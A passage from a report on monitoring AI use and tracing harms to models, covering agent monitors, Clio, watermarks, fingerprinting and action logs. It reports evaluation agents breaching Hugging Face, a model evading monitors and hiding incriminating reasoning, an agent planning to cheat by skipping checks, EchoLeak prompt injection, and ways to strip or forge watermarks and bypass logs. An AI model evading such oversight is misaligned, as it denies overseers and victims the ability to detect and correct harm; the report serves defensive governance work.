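- It rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an overeager agent moved data without permission, weakened security or did something irreversible. An unwanted deletion like the clinic's would belong in this group.
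- It rejected 99.3% of artificial cases in which hidden instructions had led an agent to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure falls to 90.2% if the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data, although the team considered most of the extra misses too minor to matter.

OpenAI has published no such percentage for the Hugging Face records. Its August technical report says that, in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout" (a rollout is the record of one agent's run), or "a multitude" in another passage. Without the number of rollouts, the share of dangerous actions flagged and the number of harmless actions flagged, the result cannot be compared with the spring figures.

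Auto-review also covers only part of what an agent does. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. They warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there unseen, or write a request that looks harmless.

Another monitor reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the version of this monitor now in use would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, about eight days after the breach began, so the monitor would have raised the alarm at least nine days sooner.

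That estimate is probably too favourable. OpenAI used the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records, and a monitor may do less well on an incident its makers have not yet studied. The estimate also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert. In late June, responders traced an earlier alert to the same evaluation and advised that the evaluation need not stop. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which may matter as much as the better monitor.

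OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) goes further and says that the company's production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This is plausible, partly because the agents' assigned task was to exploit software flaws, so the production classifiers would have flagged their answers as unsafe from the start. The classifiers would presumably also have flagged an agent that stayed within its task, so preventing the incident would be little evidence that they can tell an escape from an authorised exercise.

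OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to customers' agents that use GPT-6 Astra. The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a task, but OpenAI acknowledges that an agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, and that Astra's chain of thought contained less information that would incriminate it than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

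### Patterns across many conversations

Checking conversations one at a time cannot reveal that 500 accounts are sending nearly the same request. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built in 2024 to find such patterns. A model notes the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details. The tool converts the notes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and uses these to group similar notes. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, so that staff can look for suspicious groups without reading the conversations.

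In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. After investigating, staff concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam and removed them. Because the tool groups conversations by meaning, it also found campaigns whose wording varied too much for a search for repeated text to detect.

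In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, covering 100 million conversations a day would cost about $49,000 daily, so a developer might examine a sample instead. A sample of one million would contain about ten conversations from a campaign that produced 1,000 a day, which may be too few to stand out as a group.

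Clio's privacy rules make small groups of conversations even harder to see. For general research, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes summaries that still contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such summaries can leak private information, gives the example of discarding groups with fewer than 50 conversations. Anthropic drops both protections when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and a few authorised employees can trace the results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that even then, Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

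The team also used Clio to check the classifiers. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was and compared its ratings with the classifiers' alarms. The two agreed fairly well across groups of conversations, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, questions about network programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Because the ratings came from another model, the comparison could not reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared. The classifiers also date from 2024. The method is still an easy way to find out which kinds of conversation a monitor handles badly.

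Later systems use some of this wider context in their live checks. OpenAI says that its monitors now use more context for users it considers high-risk, and GPT-6 Astra can use safety signals from a person's earlier conversations when it answers a new one. This could help the developer catch repeat offenders sooner, since it would not have to wait for a periodic analysis. OpenAI has not published how much time this saves.

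### What the monitors cannot see

Evidence from earlier conversations helps only if the developer can connect those conversations. OpenAI's threat assessment for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. If part of the work uses another company's model, neither developer has the whole record. Account scoring can find a pattern within one account, and Clio can find many accounts doing the same thing, but both may miss a project in which every request is different and looks harmless.

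Dual-use work can serve defence as well as attack, and the text alone may not show which is intended. A security engineer often has to write a working exploit to check that a flaw is real, and an attacker writes the same code. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards, but 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders. OpenAI thus relies on the user's verified identity to distinguish defence from attack. The remaining risk is that someone takes over a trusted account, or that a trusted user goes beyond the approved work.

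Zero data retention contracts limit the slower stages of monitoring most. A classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it needs the text only for those seconds, so it can protect customers with these contracts too. But the developer cannot reread their conversations from last month when a bank reports a fraud, or run an improved monitor over their old traffic, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face records. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such contracts from Clio, even in safety investigations. OpenAI's monitor for agents complies with the contracts, so it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a task.

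A deployer's technical choices can also limit monitoring. When requests to Astra carry no lasting conversation identifier, OpenAI can still check each one and send an alert, but it cannot join them into a complete history or pause the task automatically. Business customers can have alerts about their agents sent directly to their own security staff. This could be the quickest route for a deployer like the clinic's software company, because its staff can immediately compare the alert with the action log.

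Even a monitor with full access to a conversation cannot detect what the user does outside it. Suppose a user asks for 200 letters in a bank's name and the classifier blocks the request. The developer knows within seconds that someone attempted fraud, but has no harm to report, and the user may get the letters elsewhere. If the classifier instead misses the request and an account review finds the letters four days later, the developer can ban the user that day but still does not know whether the user sent the letters or whether anyone paid. It will find out only if the bank, the police or a victim traces the fraud back to the model.

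## Tests of tracing an output to a particular model

A bank investigating a fraudulent letter may have only the letter. It does not know whether a person or a model wrote it, or which developer to ask. The police face the same problem with a faked image or malware, and a company attacked by an agent may have only a list of network requests. The table ranks the evidence that can link such material to a model, from strongest to weakest.

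| Evidence | What the investigator needs | The most it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Match in the developer's logs | The text or action, and a developer that kept its records | Version, account and time |
| Account name or API key | Malware, a script or a server record that contains it | Account |
| Watermark | A long enough passage and the developer's detection tool | The developer or service that added the mark |
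| Fingerprint | A running model that answers questions | Family, often the version |
| Style | One or more texts | Probable family |

A family is a developer's line of related models, such as GPT or Claude, and a version is one release. An API key is the code a program sends with each request so the developer knows which account to charge.

### Searching the developer's records

If the developer has kept its model's outputs, it can search them for the letter. A verbatim match of 200 words is practically conclusive, because separate conversations almost never produce the same long passage. The record also shows whether the model wrote the letter or the user pasted it in. Short, predictable text is weaker evidence. Many unrelated agents may issue the same one-line deletion command, so in the clinic's case the developer also needs the time and the request identifier.

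A fraudster can also reword the letter before sending it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool by Krishna and colleagues that searches stored outputs for passages with a similar meaning. Its accuracy was 100% on unaltered passages, but below 60% after another model had reworded them several times. A search by meaning also has a base-rate problem. If it wrongly matched one stored output in a million, a search of one day's 100 million conversations would return 100 false matches. The bank can reduce that number by supplying the date, the language and the names in the letter.

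With an API key, the developer can skip the search. Malware that calls a model while it runs needs a key, and a careless author may leave it in the code. The developer can then look up the account even if it kept none of the text, which makes a key especially useful when the customer has a zero data retention contract. But if the key was stolen, the account belongs to another victim.

### How a text watermark works

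Without a log match or a key, the investigator has to rely on the text itself. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way for developers to mark text as their model writes it. A model writes one token at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. The watermark changes these scores slightly:

1. A secret rule turns the previous token into the starting value for a random number generator.
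2. The generator splits the vocabulary into "green" tokens, which the watermark favours, and "red" ones. The split depends on the previous token, so it keeps changing through the text.
3. The system adds a fixed amount to the score of each green token, and the model then chooses as usual. If several words would fit, it will probably choose a green one. If only one fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it still writes that word.

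Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the splits and count the green tokens, without access to the model. The test compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the letter has 200 tokens, 130 of them green. Chance would produce about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1, so z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. A person who didn't know the rule would write 130 or more green tokens about once in 75,000 letters of this length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, for a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, so this letter would just count as marked.

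*A Watermark for Large Language Models* reports a test of the method on about 500 news-like texts of 200 tokens, written by the small model OPT-1.3B. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test caught 98.4% of them. It mostly missed predictable texts, such as passages the model had memorised from human writing. With the most predictable quarter of the texts left out, it caught all the rest. Program code is often predictable too, and much of it is short. Even if every token is green, a text needs at least 16 tokens to reach a z of 4, so a one-line delete command may be too short to carry a detectable mark.

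The false-positive rate is low enough for testing a letter that the bank already suspects, but less suitable for mass scanning. An email provider that checked 10 million human-written messages a day would get about 300 false alarms daily. The real number could be higher. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score is an approximation and produces more false positives than the formula predicts. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name 50 times gains 50 green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

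### From the mark to an account

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes this watermark as "zero-bit", meaning the test shows only whether the mark is present. To identify an account, a developer could give each account its own secret rule and test the letter against all of them. With a million accounts and a threshold of 4, however, chance would produce about 30 wrong matches. Raising the threshold to about 6.5 would bring the risk of a wrong match across the whole search back to about 3 in 100,000. A 200-token letter would then need 147 green tokens instead of 129. Most of the texts in the OPT test would probably have met the higher threshold.

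Light editing does not remove the mark from a long text. Suppose someone who knows the secret rule changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text, choosing each change to do the most damage. At least 600 green tokens would remain, and z would still be about 6.3. Having another model reword the whole text removes the mark much more effectively. Sadasivan and colleagues did this repeatedly with passages of about 300 tokens, and detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Human raters still rated most of the reworded passages highly for preserving the content.

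Forging a watermark could damage an investigation more than removing one. Sadasivan and colleagues sent a watermarked model many requests and learned enough about its green lists to write their own text that the detector attributed to the model. Someone could do this to make a developer look responsible for a harmful text. A watermark is therefore a good reason to search that developer's logs, but it should not replace the search.

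Google DeepMind ran the first large live trial of a text watermark. Dathathri, See and colleagues described the system, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. It also nudges the model's choice of words, and according to Nature Asia it has one mode that preserves text quality and another that gives up a little quality for a stronger mark. Google DeepMind compared about 20 million responses from live chats with its Gemini model and found no loss of quality in the first mode. That result removed a practical objection to watermarks, but it is little evidence of how often investigators could trace a harmful text, because the team measured detection separately, on publicly available models.

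SynthID also marks images, audio and video. Google DeepMind says that the text mark covers the Gemini app and website, and that its scanner can help determine whether all or part of a file came from Google's AI tools. The police could therefore check a faked image for Google's mark in one step. A negative result would rule out very little, because the image could have come from another developer's model or lost its mark.

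### The limit on detectors without a watermark

If the text carries no mark, a detector has to rely on differences in how people and models naturally write. Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on how well any such detector can do:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TV is the total variation distance between machine and human writing. For any set of possible texts, a model and a person each have some probability of producing a text in that set, and TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets.

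The limit follows almost directly from that definition. A detector flags some set of texts, so the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. The area under this maximum detection rate, taken across all false-positive rates, gives the formula. With TV at 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV above 0.55.

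*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that an investigator may have more than one text. As the number of independent samples grows, TV for the collection approaches 1 exponentially fast. If the bank had 200 independent letters and TV for a single letter were 0.2, TV for the collection would be at least 0.98, and the limit on AUROC would rise above 0.999. However, letters from one fraud campaign are rarely independent. If a model wrote one letter and the fraudster changed only the names, 200 copies would provide little more evidence than one.

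The limit also does not determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, but recent models' ordinary writing is still easy to tell from human writing. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called ATLAS on texts of 90 to 220 words. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.997, even on new topics and with newer model versions, which by the formula means TV was above 0.9. However, the texts were unaltered, and a fraudster could make TV much smaller by asking for a letter in a particular person's style.

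The formula applies to any two sources of text, including two models. An investigator who already knows that a machine wrote the letter has the harder problem of telling one model from another.

### Identifying a model that still answers questions

Tracing an output is much easier if the investigator can query the model. For example, if the letter came from a commercial writing service that does not disclose which model it uses, the bank can open an account and test the model.

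Asking a model for its name is unreliable. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and that several other models named the wrong company. Consistent wrong answers can still help identify a model. Their tool, also called LLMmap, sends eight queries, including harmful requests, which different models refuse in different words. A trained classifier compares the answers with those of 42 known versions. It identified the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight queries and about 90% with three. Accuracy was 81% for versions left out of its training, when it had only a stored example of their answers.

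These results depend heavily on how the service has set up its model. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tested models under 18 sets of instructions, many of them long and taken from real assistants for tasks such as coding, shopping and medical diagnosis. LLMmap identified only 36.6% of the models, or 57.4% when it had reference answers collected under similar instructions. Its questions are fixed, and a filter for off-topic requests would have rejected them in 133 of 144 cases. Li and colleagues' own tool identified 80.6% of the models. It asks questions that suit the service, gives part of each reply to the candidate models, and compares how they continue it.

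Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular use, can also make models hard to tell apart. LLMmap did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mainly because it confused the model with a fine-tuned descendant. However, a harm investigation may mainly need to identify the parent model, since a flaw in the parent can persist in its descendants.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of whether one model was derived from another. The test gives the suspect model and a possible parent the same random sentence beginnings and counts how often they choose the same next token. It also compares the suspect with unrelated control models, and reports a relationship only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90%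 of the existing relationships, and 90–95% of those it reported were real. Results were similar with 500 prompts when the most informative ones were chosen.

Precision depended heavily on the choice of controls. It fell below 10% when the team used only four random controls on its more varied collection of models, because models for the same task, such as coding, resemble each other without being related. With more prompts, the test found more real descendants but also more accidental resemblances. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody had tried to disguise them.

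Two later tests suggest very different levels of success. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) measured how small changes to multiple-choice questions shift the probabilities a model gives to the four answers. Its method found the documented parent in all 22 cases, whereas LLMmap found it in 5. But the method needs those probabilities, which a customer of a writing service would not normally see. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used only the text of the answers. Its test collection includes fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). At a false-positive rate of 1%, its method recognised 40% of the derived models.

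| Test | Models compared | Inputs to the suspect model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | 42 versions | 8 | Right version in 95.3% of cases |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Over 600 small models | 3,000, or 500 selected ones | Found 80–90% of descendants |
| Li and colleagues | 27 candidates | 3 opening questions with follow-ups | Right model in 80.6% of cases |
| Zeng and colleagues | 19 possible parents | 13,594, with answer probabilities | Right parent in 22 of 22 cases |
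| Han and colleagues | 13 sources, 149 suspects | 20 queries, 10 answers each | Found 40% of derived models at 1% false positives |

Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce false matches when there are many candidates. If the bank used Han and colleagues' method to compare the writing service with 100 possible parents, only one of which is the true parent, it would on average get one false match and have a 40% chance of finding the right one. Reporting several candidates may be better. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of models containing all the true sources with a chosen level of confidence.

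Even a correct result identifies only the model running on the day of the test. In the clinic's case, a fingerprint taken on day 20 could identify the model behind the assistant that day, but the software company switches between models and might have used the other one on day 0.

### Identifying the source of a leftover text

If the service has closed or the bank never knew which service the fraudster used, only the letter is left to examine. Ko and colleagues designed ATLAS mainly for this situation. They adapted five copies of a language model, each to predict the writing of one model family: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama. ATLAS checks which copy best predicts the text, token by token, and limits how much any single token can affect the result.

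| Text to identify | Right family (guessing = 20%) |
|---|---|
| Familiar topics, familiar versions | 99.7% |
| New topics and instructions | 98.0% |
| Newer versions | 84.3% |
| Both new | 74.3% |

An investigator's results will probably be closer to those in the last two rows, because developers release new versions often and a detector is unlikely to have been trained on fraud letters from a model released the week before. Retraining takes fairly little data, however. With 1,000 sample texts per family, ATLAS still recognised 80% of the texts from newer versions.

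A more serious problem is that one developer's model can write like another's. Ko and colleagues also tested ATLAS on texts from other companies' models, with only GPT, Claude and Gemini as possible sources. It attributed 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts to Claude, as well as 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM 5.2's. It attributed 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT. A fraud letter written with Kimi could therefore lead the bank to Anthropic, which would search its logs and find no record of the letter.

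Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can cause such a resemblance. ATLAS correctly identified the source for all six models that developers had openly distilled from GPT, Claude or Gemini. Ko and colleagues do not assume that the Chinese models were also distilled. A "none of these" option would not have prevented the wrong attributions. With that option, ATLAS rejected about 70% of the texts from two unrelated models, but at most 0.4% of those from the seven recent models the team examined, including these four.

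Program code can also carry a recognisable style. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites a classifier by Bisztray and colleagues that was 95.4% accurate at identifying which of five models had written a piece of code, and *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports more than 97% accuracy in telling GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o. Both figures come from choosing among a few known models. *AICD Bench* (2026) describes attribution to individual models as increasingly impractical as their number grows, and tests attribution to model families instead.

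Malware also rarely reaches an investigator as the model wrote it. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that programmers test code, reformat it and remove unused parts. Its method therefore tests whether most of a set of samples came from one particular model. This could help an investigator who has seized a folder of scripts, but not one who has only a single file. Style is probably even less useful for tracing network requests, since the target system determines most of their wording.

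### From a likely model to a person and a harm

Most of these tests take little time once the investigator has the material. Zeng and colleagues needed under seven minutes per model on one graphics processor, even with thousands of inputs, and LLMmap needs only eight answers. Finding the right developer and getting it to search its records is likely to take much longer. The bank could use a style test to decide which developer to ask first, but with only a handful of large developers, it might do better to send the letter to all of them at once.

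If the harm is serious enough to report, even an uncertain attribution could affect when the developer must report it. A style match alone would probably not create the "reasonable belief" that starts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, because other companies' models often resemble Claude or GPT. A watermark in a document already linked to the harm might create that belief, even before the developer has found the account that generated the document.

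Finding the account does not establish who operated it. Someone may have stolen the account holder's key, or the account may belong to a deployer with thousands of users. To identify the operator, investigators need payment details, network addresses or the deployer's user records.

Even if the developer finds the bank letter word for word in its logs and the police identify the customer who requested it, this doesn't prove that the model caused the harm. The victim may have paid because of a phone call the next day, or the fraudster may have had an old template that would have worked just as well.

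## What agent action logs record and who holds them

An agent that cancels a booking or deletes a file may leave no text to compare with a model's writing. Investigators then depend on its action log. The log helps only if somebody recorded the right details and still has them. Several organisations usually hold different parts of it.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a list of records that could explain why an agent caused harm. Possible causes include flaws in the model or the software around it, circumstances such as a malicious email, and mistakes in how the agent understood or carried out its task. The table combines this list with the details an investigator needs to trace an action from one organisation to another. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as a command to a database.

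| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the deployer and the user | Whether anyone asked for the action |
| Emails, web pages and files the agent read | Whether a hidden instruction redirected it |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and how to rerun the task |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did and what came back |
| Credentials, such as passwords and keys | Whose authority the agent used |
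| Network destinations | Which outside systems it reached |
| Synchronised times | The order of events in different systems |
| Links between cooperating agents | Which agent gave another its task |
| Stored reasoning | Why the agent probably chose the action |

The scaffolding, the software that passes instructions to the model and carries out its tool calls, needs its own log. If a coding agent fails to fix a bug, for example, someone reading only the model's log may conclude that the model ignored an error message when the scaffolding never passed the message on.

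Stored reasoning can be informative. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. They also cite research showing that written reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer, and that penalising suspicious reasoning in training can lead a model to hide such reasoning. An investigator should therefore check the reasoning against the tool calls.

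Outsiders can establish little without these records. In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant disclose private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices left out the details. Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. They would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to find out.

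### One missing field

An invented case shows how much can depend on a single detail. A travel agency runs coordinating agents that hand out tasks to helper agents. One night a helper cancels 60 valid reservations on a hotel's website. The agency's log contains the helper's instruction to cancel, all 60 tool calls, the hotel's confirmations, the model version and the password. It has no identifier linking the helper's task to the coordinator that assigned it. Three coordinators were active at the time:

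- Coordinator A had a request from an employee to cancel duplicate bookings.
- Coordinator B had read an email with a hidden instruction to cancel every booking at the hotel.
- Coordinator C had a request to compare prices and nothing else.

If A assigned the task, the agent probably misjudged which bookings were duplicates. If B did, an outsider attacked the agency. If C did, the agent acted without instructions from anyone, and the model's developer would urgently want to know.

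The agency tries to work out from the times which coordinator assigned the helper's task. The coordinators assigned tasks at 02:04, 02:06 and 02:07, and the helper started at 02:06 by its own clock. But that clock may be wrong by three minutes either way, so any of the three could have assigned the task. The agency can't tell which one did unless it also stored the coordinators' own messages.

This gap may be common. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the memory systems built for agents may not support this kind of tracing, especially when several agents work together.

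### Who holds which records

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, the services that host and run models, deployers, and users to each secure the systems they control. Records of an agent's actions are split among much the same parties, though tool providers and victims also hold some.

| Party | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
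| Developer | Model inputs and outputs, full reasoning, exact version, customer account | Effects in other systems |
| Cloud host | Which customer used a server or internet address, and when | The purpose of the traffic |
| Deployer | Instructions, tool calls and results, credentials, end user's identity | Full reasoning, changes to the model |
| Tool provider | Requests received, key or account used, changes made | The instruction behind a request |
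| Victim | The damage, its time and often an internet address | The agent, its operator and the model |

Who holds the records depends on how the product works. If a cloud company runs the model on its own servers, that company, rather than the developer, may hold the inputs and outputs. An agent that uses the developer's browser, as OpenAI's Operator did, leaves more records with the developer than one that uses the customer's browser. Users may hold the only record of which permissions they gave an agent or which software they had installed. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to volunteer these details, as many software companies do after a program crashes.

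The deployer is usually in the best position to keep a complete log. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) points out that all of the model's inputs, and every tool call before it takes effect, pass through the scaffolding. It is less clear whether deployers use this advantage. Goli, an engineer at the bank Capital One, writes in the opinion article *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (2026) that security teams know what an agent is allowed to do but may be unable to prove what it did.

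The number of deployers adds to the problem. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. About half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many of the organisations running these agents presumably have nobody who investigates incidents.

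### From an internet address to an operator

A website normally records the visitor's internet address, the time, the page requested and the browser's name, which the visitor's software supplies and can falsify. If the agent runs on rented servers, the address belongs to a cloud host. Many customers may share that address or use it one after another, so the host needs an exact time to identify the right one. The host may also refuse to name the customer without a court order. If it does name the customer, the website's operator learns only who deployed the agent, and the deployer still has to work out which user and model were involved.

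Suppose a website's operator notices damage 12 days after an AI agent caused it, and the cloud host and then the deployer each take a week to answer the operator's questions. The developer then hears of the case on day 26. If the developer deletes its records after 30 days, it has four days left to find them.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a victim may recognise that an AI agent attacked it without knowing whose agent it was. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount that Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents ran on its models. They came from an internal evaluation, so OpenAI was both developer and operator. If a customer had deployed the agents, investigators would have had to find and question that customer too.

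Signed requests could shorten the search considerably. They would work like this:

1. The operator publishes a digital key under its own name and keeps a matching secret key.
2. When its agent contacts a website, the operator's software adds an identifier for the task and signs the request with the secret key. The signature covers the content and the time, so nobody can reuse it for a different request.
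3. The website checks the signature with the published key and stores the identifier.
4. If something goes wrong, the website sends the identifier to the operator, which looks up the task in its log.

An identifier without a signature is much weaker, because anyone can copy it. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test in which agents run by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. The agents impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title. Signatures would not have prevented the impersonation, but they would have shown that the requests came from Trajectory. Signatures can also protect messages between agents, which would have helped the travel agency. The filings to NIST summarised by the Technology Policy Institute include one such system, JACS.

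The main drawback of agent identifiers is reduced privacy. If an agent always uses the same identifier, websites can combine their records and follow one person's activity across the internet. Using a new identifier for each task would prevent most of this tracking, but the operator would have to record which user each identifier belonged to.

Signatures are also easy to leave out. A criminal can run an agent without them, and a website can hardly reject every unsigned request when ordinary visitors' browsers do not sign theirs. An agent that escapes its sandbox by an unexpected route may also bypass the software that adds the signature. Signatures are therefore most useful when an honest operator's agent makes a mistake through its normal connection. A signature on the false tip to the Philadelphia police could have given the department a company to contact in July, if anyone there had checked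 it.

### What developers disclose, and what GovAI proposes

Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. Seven clearly described user monitoring and six offered channels for reporting problems, but only Microsoft and NVIDIA described a way to trace downstream events to their source. Neither company describes an identifier that a victim could use to find an agent's operator. NVIDIA relies on watermarks in its models' outputs, which would not help the hotel, and Microsoft offers customers tools for monitoring their own applications. The survey covers only what companies publish, so the developers' internal records may be better.

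Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A complaint is much easier to investigate if it includes the conversation's identifier. OpenAI's users can include one in their feedback, which lets staff find the matching log. The hotel has no identifier to give because it was never part of the conversation.

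GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, recommends that lawmakers require more reliable attribution of agents and specify which data frontier developers must preserve. It argues that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, were too limited to answer important questions. Requiring developers to preserve data would address part of this, since investigators cannot later recover records that a developer chose not to keep. But a rule for developers alone would not fix the travel agency's log. The identifier was missing from the deployer's system, so deployers would need a similar rule.

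### The federal practices on evidence

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments for AI models. According to Hoefer, organisations following them should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root causes. They should then write an after-action report and strengthen controls before the system resumes work.

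Several of the preparatory steps would also produce better records. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend routing any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which can record the destinations. They also recommend written instructions that state each task's limits, and controls on any channel through which an agent could run a model unmonitored. Another recommendation is single-use infrastructure, which an organisation discards after a task, so the log has to be stored elsewhere or it will be lost with the system.

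The log can also show whether an event was a control incident. An event counts as one only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent's action. A control incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The travel agency cannot tell whether the cancellations were a control incident, because it doesn't know whether they came from the employee's request, the malicious email or neither.

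An agent with broad access to a system may also be able to alter the system's log. The agencies advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Somebody outside the system must keep a copy of the latest code, because an intruder could otherwise recalculate the whole chain. *Halo-record* (Mirko Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source log of this kind. A software vendor runs the log but cannot edit it, and the vendor's customer can verify it. A hash chain cannot reveal an action that the system never recorded.

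A complete and secure log can still be useless if nobody can search it in time. Zeljka Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that CISA wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they could use the logs during an attack.

### How long the records last

Retention periods vary widely. The table compares the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems with the company terms that Darinor and Ezell et al. describe.

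| Rule or policy | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months, once the rules apply |
| OpenAI's default for business access | Requests and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic's default in 2025 | Requests and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic, after detecting a violation | Requests and outputs | Up to two years |
| Zero data retention contract | Requests and outputs | None, unless the law requires it |

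If the product counted as high-risk, the EU rule would bind the software company and the clinic in the earlier example, but not the model's developer. The Commission's proposed postponement of the high-risk rules would include this one.

Keeping logs for 30 days is long enough for some incidents but too short for others. OpenAI noticed the activity behind the Hugging Face breach about eight days after the breach began, while Anthropic took about two months to detect the false police tip. Both incidents came from the developers' own testing, but if a customer's agent had sent the tip, a 30-day log would have expired before anyone looked for it. In the clinic's case, the developer's employee understands the software company's message on day 30, the day the developer's copy of the delete command would expire.

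Anthropic's two-year retention period would not have helped the clinic, because it applies only after the company detects a violation. Logs of harmful activity that monitoring classifies as routine stay under the 30-day limit, even though this kind of harm is the most likely to be discovered late.

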